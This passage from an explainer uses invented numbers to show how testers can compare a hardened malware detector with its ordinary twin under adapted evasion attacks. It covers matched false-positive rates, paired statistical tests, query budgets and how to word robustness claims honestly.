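The following numbers are invented. Testers lower the threshold of a hardened detector's ordinary twin so that both detectors have a false positive rate of 0.1%. Adapted attacks can make up to 2,000 queries on each of 200 seeds, and the seeds are the same for both detectors.

| | Hardened detector evaded | Hardened detector not evaded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twin evaded | 55 | 125 | 180 |
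| Ordinary twin not evaded | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Total | 60 | 140 | 200 |

The evasion rate is 90% for the ordinary twin and 30% for the hardened detector. At the twin's original threshold, which flagged only 0.05% of benign files, its evasion rate was 97%. Comparing the hardened detector with that version would have shown a reduction in evasion of 67 percentage points, but 7 of those points would have been due to the twin's higher threshold rather than to hardening.

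Only the 130 seeds on which the detectors differ can show that one is better. If hardening made no difference, each of these seeds would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The chance of a split as uneven as 125 to 5 would be less than one in 10³⁰. The difference of 60 points has a 95% interval of about 53 to 67 points:

60 ± 1.96 × √(125 + 5 − 120²/200) / 200 × 100 ≈ 60 ± 7.5

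This interval is valid only if the seeds are unrelated. If they formed 20 groups of ten near-copies, it could be as wide as 36 to 84 points. The result would still favour the hardened detector, but by a much less certain amount. The interval also applies only to these two trained models. Training involves random choices, so a claim about the hardening method requires training each detector several times.

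At a budget of 20,000 queries, the hardened detector's evasion rate rises to 75%. The twin's rate must be at least 90%, because evasions found with smaller budgets still count. The gap has therefore shrunk to between 15 and 25 percentage points.

If "more robust" means a lower evasion rate at a fixed query budget, the hardened detector is more robust at both budgets. But advertising only the result at the smaller budget would be misleading, because an attacker with ten times as many queries evades the hardened detector on most seeds.

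The testers measure effort by the median number of queries, which is the number needed to evade a detector on half of the seeds. Say the median is 400 for the twin and 5,000 for the hardened detector. At one cent per query, the median evasion costs $4 against the twin and $50 against the hardened detector. The $50 would put off someone who expects to earn $20 from a file, but not someone who expects to earn $1,000. After the smaller test, the testers would have known only that the hardened detector's median was above 2,000. Averaging the queries used in its 60 successful evasions would have given a figure below that.

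If the hardened detector was trained on the same attacks used in these tests, these figures don't measure how well it handles unfamiliar ones. The hidden attack is included to test that. If the hidden attack evades the twin on 88% of seeds and the hardened detector on 70%, some of the protection carries over, but the advantage is only 18 percentage points.

In its strongest sense, robustness means that no evasive sample exists. That is false for the 150 seeds on which the hardened detector has failed and unproven for the other 50.

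The five seeds on which only the hardened detector failed may point to a weakness that the hardening introduced. The search may also have missed evasions of the ordinary twin on those seeds, and repeating it could help to show whether it did. For each of the 55 seeds in the top left cell, the attacker evaded each detector, but perhaps with different files, so an operator who ran both detectors might block some of those files. Measuring how well the detectors work together requires a separate attack that tries to evade both at once.

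### Four evasions against none

Many tests produce much smaller numbers. Imagine that an attack evades an ordinary detector on 4 of 100 shared seeds and a hardened one on none. The detectors differ on only four seeds. If they were equally robust, all four differences would favour the hardened detector with a probability of (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A difference in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the exact paired test doubles this:

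p = 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125

If hardening did nothing, one in eight tests with four differing seeds would still give a result this one-sided (p = 0.125). Five evasions against none would give p = 0.0625, and six against none would give p = 0.031, below the usual cut-off of 0.05. If the true evasion rates are 4% and 0%, a new test with 200 seeds would have about an 80% chance of giving a p-value below that cut-off.

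The other problem is that the attack failed on 96% of seeds even against a detector with no defence, and more seeds would not fix that. Unless the ordinary detector is unusually robust, the attack is too weak to test the hardened one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends comparing results example by example but gives no method for judging whether a difference is due to chance, so testers need a statistical method for that.

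### What the testers can claim

A published result should identify the version of each detector and the date of the test, because updates can undo hardening. The AI Security Institute's principles recommend regular reassessment because new bypasses keep appearing. Releasing the detectors and the attack code makes it easier for others to check the result. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* examined ten defences, but had to rebuild seven of them first because they had no public code.

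The wordings below use the invented figures, apart from the last row, which uses the earlier example of 850 proofs for 1,000 files.

| Result | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| Lower evasion rate at matched false positive rates | "With up to 2,000 queries per seed, our adapted attacks evaded the hardened detector on 30% of 200 seeds and its ordinary twin on 90%. Both flagged 0.1% of benign files. With 20,000 queries, the hardened detector's rate rose to 75%." |
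| Higher cost per evasion | "The median evasion took 5,000 queries against the hardened detector and 400 against its twin, with unfinished searches included as censored." |
| Advantage against a hidden attack | "An attack that the developers had not seen evaded the hardened detector on 70% of seeds and its twin on 88%. We have not tested other new attacks." |
| No advantage over the threshold control | "The hardened detector resisted these attacks no better than an ordinary one that flags as many benign files." |
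| No evasions of the hardened detector, many of the twin | "These attacks often evaded the twin but found no evasion of the hardened detector within the budget. Other attacks may succeed." |
| Four evasions against none in 100 seeds | "The test was too weak to show whether the detectors differ." |
| A proof for some of the files | "For 850 of 1,000 malicious test files, no change in the stated set can evade the detector. The proof does not cover other files or other changes." |
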